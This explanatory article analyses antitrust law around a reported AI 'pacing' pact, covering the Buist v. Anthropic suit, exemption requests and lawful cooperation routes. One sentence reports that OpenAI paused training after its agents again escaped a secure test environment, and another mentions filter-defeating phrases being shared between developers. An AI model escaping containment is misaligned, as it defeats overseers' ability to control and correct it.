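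### Buist v. Anthropic

The four plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They sued in the federal court for Northern California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. Their only claim is under section 1, and they ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

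The plaintiffs' case starts from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describe what the plaintiffs say happened around the essay.

| Date in 2026 | What the plaintiffs cite |
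|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and company representatives begin to meet regularly |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes industry-wide coordination. Elon Musk replies "Dario is right" within about an hour, Sam Altman agrees and commits OpenAI to the plan's first step, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it the right path |
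| 14 September | Altman says that OpenAI will not wait for an antitrust exemption |
| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |

The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixing cases usually rely on secret meetings and leaked emails. As Stan explains, they also cite the executives' own caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

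The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may independently decide to slow down. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

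The plaintiffs say that a subscription buys access to a stream of improvements, so a subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement is overcharged. Nobody alleges that prices rose. If the pact made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, each subscriber would lose $24 a year, or $72 after damages are tripled. For ten million subscribers, the tripled damages would total $720 million a year.

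The claim has several weak points, starting with whether an agreement existed. The plaintiffs must prove a commitment to a common scheme, which takes more than agreement with an essay. None of the statements in the table sets a date, a length of delay or a limit on capabilities. In 2017 a federal judge in Georgia ruled for Delta and AirTran, whose passengers had accused the airlines of using public calls with investors to coordinate baggage fees. Companies may also lobby together, even if their aim is to restrain competition, and according to Huamani, the July statement was partly an appeal for government help in slowing automated AI development worldwide. The regular meetings could matter more than anything the executives posted, and the plaintiffs can ask for the meeting notes if the case reaches the exchange of evidence.

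The injury is even harder to prove. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product on sale, according to Levine. METR's measurements from November, two months after the essay, show little sign of a slowdown. A jury would have to imagine the models that subscribers would have had without the agreement. The request for an injunction may be stronger than the claim for money, because it requires only a threatened injury. These plaintiffs also bought directly from the companies they accuse, unlike the ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft.

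It is also uncertain whether the per se rule would apply. Judges are reluctant to use it on unfamiliar arrangements, and no American court seems to have ruled on an agreement to improve a product more slowly for safety. But even if a court applied the rule of reason instead, *Professional Engineers* would still block the companies' most natural defence.

The case is at an early stage. When Levine last updated his account, on 3 October, the court had not certified a class and the companies had not responded. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins was set for 23 December.

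### The request for an exemption

Suppose a two-month delay would save each of two rival developers $1 billion in expected accident costs. The delay would also cost a developer $3 billion in lost business if its rival carried on, but only $0.5 billion if both waited. Neither will wait alone, because it would lose $2 billion overall. Both would agree to wait, because each would then gain $0.5 billion, but antitrust law forbids that agreement.

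Two cement makers who want to raise their prices have the same incentives, since each would lose customers by acting alone and both would profit by acting together. An enforcer who looks only at the companies' incentives can't tell the safety pact from the cartel, because they differ in how they affect everyone else.

Amodei asked for the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies then seem to have sought something wider. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to the headline, the administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

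FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The requests are less contradictory than he suggests, since a company that expects no regulation soon might reasonably want an antitrust exemption in the meantime. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

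The suspicion has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. If everyone stops for six months, the leader will still be ahead at the end. A sincere executive and a cynical one would therefore ask for the same waiver, which is a reason to judge the request by its terms rather than by the executive's character.

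Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Both are from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. But they propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Separating the talks from the exemption is sensible, because much of what the companies say they want to discuss is probably legal already.

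The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, collected unsigned opinions from lawyers and economists in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most showed little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Several wanted no exemption at all, and one of these thought the developers had shown that they needed regulation in advance instead. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all. At least one would have accepted an exemption, fearing a slippery slope without one. The Chamber selected this small group, and its views carry no legal weight, but they are notable because a business lobby's panel might be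 expected to favor an exemption for businesses.

### Three cases under current law

| Conduct | Likely treatment | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays alone | Lawful | Evidence that it had arranged for rivals to follow |
| Rivals share safety test results | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Release dates, prices or training plans in the exchange |
| Rivals agree on a common delay | Probably illegal, whatever the motive | Approval under a statute |

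Anthropic was the first case. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026). Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not prohibit a company from deciding on its own to slow its work.

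The *Buist* plaintiffs could still use the delay as evidence. If OpenAI and Google announced similar delays in the same month, the plaintiffs would argue that the companies were carrying out the September agreement. Each company would need to show that it had its own reasons. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, which is a very strong reason. A promise to wait "if the others do" is riskier because it resembles an offer that the others can accept.

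A lawful delay by one company may not achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction. But his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China. On that view, even a legal pact among American developers would not be enough.

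Sharing test results is the second case. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published what they found. If one developer discovers a phrase that defeats its filters and warns the others, customers lose nothing. The exchange becomes a problem when it also reveals what each company will release and when. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy at the University of Chicago, warned that a private alliance of technology companies to share sensitive security information risked breaching section 1. That risk seems manageable. An independent body could collect the results, remove prices and release dates, and pass on the rest. An antitrust lawyer could attend whenever the companies met. Each company would then have to decide for itself what to do about the findings.

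In the third case, the companies also agree that none of them will release until April, which is an agreement about output. A jointly written condition, such as not testing a model that can hack until the test machines are isolated, would be easier to defend than a date, because a company that met it early could go ahead and the companies could still compete to be first. But if they also promised to wait until the slowest was ready, the condition would have the same effect as an agreed date.

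Eleven days after the suit, leaders of all four defendants or their parent companies signed the White House accord. The accord is also joint action by rivals, but it concerns controls and audits and does not set a pace for AI development. If it did, the president's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court answered that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not provided.

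### Lawful routes to cooperation

Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through options that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The four routes compared here differ most in whom they bind.

| Route | What it requires | Protection | Risk of shielding a cartel |
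|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A full description of the plan to the Justice Department | The department says whether it currently intends to sue | Low |
| Standard-setting body | Open procedures and balanced voting | Rule of reason, and lower damages for the body itself | Moderate |
| Government-supervised agreement | A presidential finding and the attorney general's approval | A defence in court | Moderate, if officials really supervise |
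| Statutory exemption | An act of Congress | Whatever Congress writes | High, unless narrow and temporary |

The Justice Department can answer a request for a business review letter quickly when it wants to. In July 2020 it told six drug makers that it would not challenge their plan to share information about manufacturing capacity for Covid antibodies, with safeguards against exchanging prices. A letter would suit the sharing of test results. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*, and the department can change its mind. These limits also mean that a letter would give a cartel little protection. An administration could still use letters to favour companies it liked, so the department should publish each request along with its answer.

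Hassabis had proposed an industry-wide standards body in July. Such bodies have mostly done useful work, but companies have sometimes abused them. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of a fire safety association with 230 recruits, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipe. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law applied to the steel pipe makers. An AI standards body could similarly adopt a test that only the largest developers can afford. Its members should therefore include customers, independent researchers and small developers, with enough votes to defeat the largest developers. Since 2004 a standards body that registers with the government has had to pay only single damages, rather than the usual triple, if it loses an antitrust case, but this limit does not cover the companies taking part.

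Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is probably the most promising existing law for allowing AI companies to agree on a common delay. It lets the president approve a voluntary agreement between competitors after finding that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires after at most five years unless the government renews it. Companies that keep to the terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power for medical supplies in 2020. Its use for slowing AI research is untested, and a president who has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" is unlikely to try it. The officials who attend would also need to understand the models, because otherwise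 the companies could divide up the market at a meeting without the officials noticing.

Congress can exempt any conduct from antitrust law, but exemptions are hard to repeal. It gave insurers a broad one in 1945 and withdrew it for health insurance only in January 2021. An exemption for AI safety would need to list the permitted subjects, exclude prices, wages and customers, and lapse after perhaps two years. It would also need to let any developer join and require the companies to file each agreement publicly. An agency would need the power to cancel agreements, and would have to judge whether a delay was long enough to fix the problem or only long enough to protect the leading developer's position.

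An agency able to judge that could set the pace itself. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction by November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit and resident evaluators among the principles he now wants in legislation. When the law imposes a delay, the companies don't need to agree on one, so *Professional Engineers* is no obstacle.
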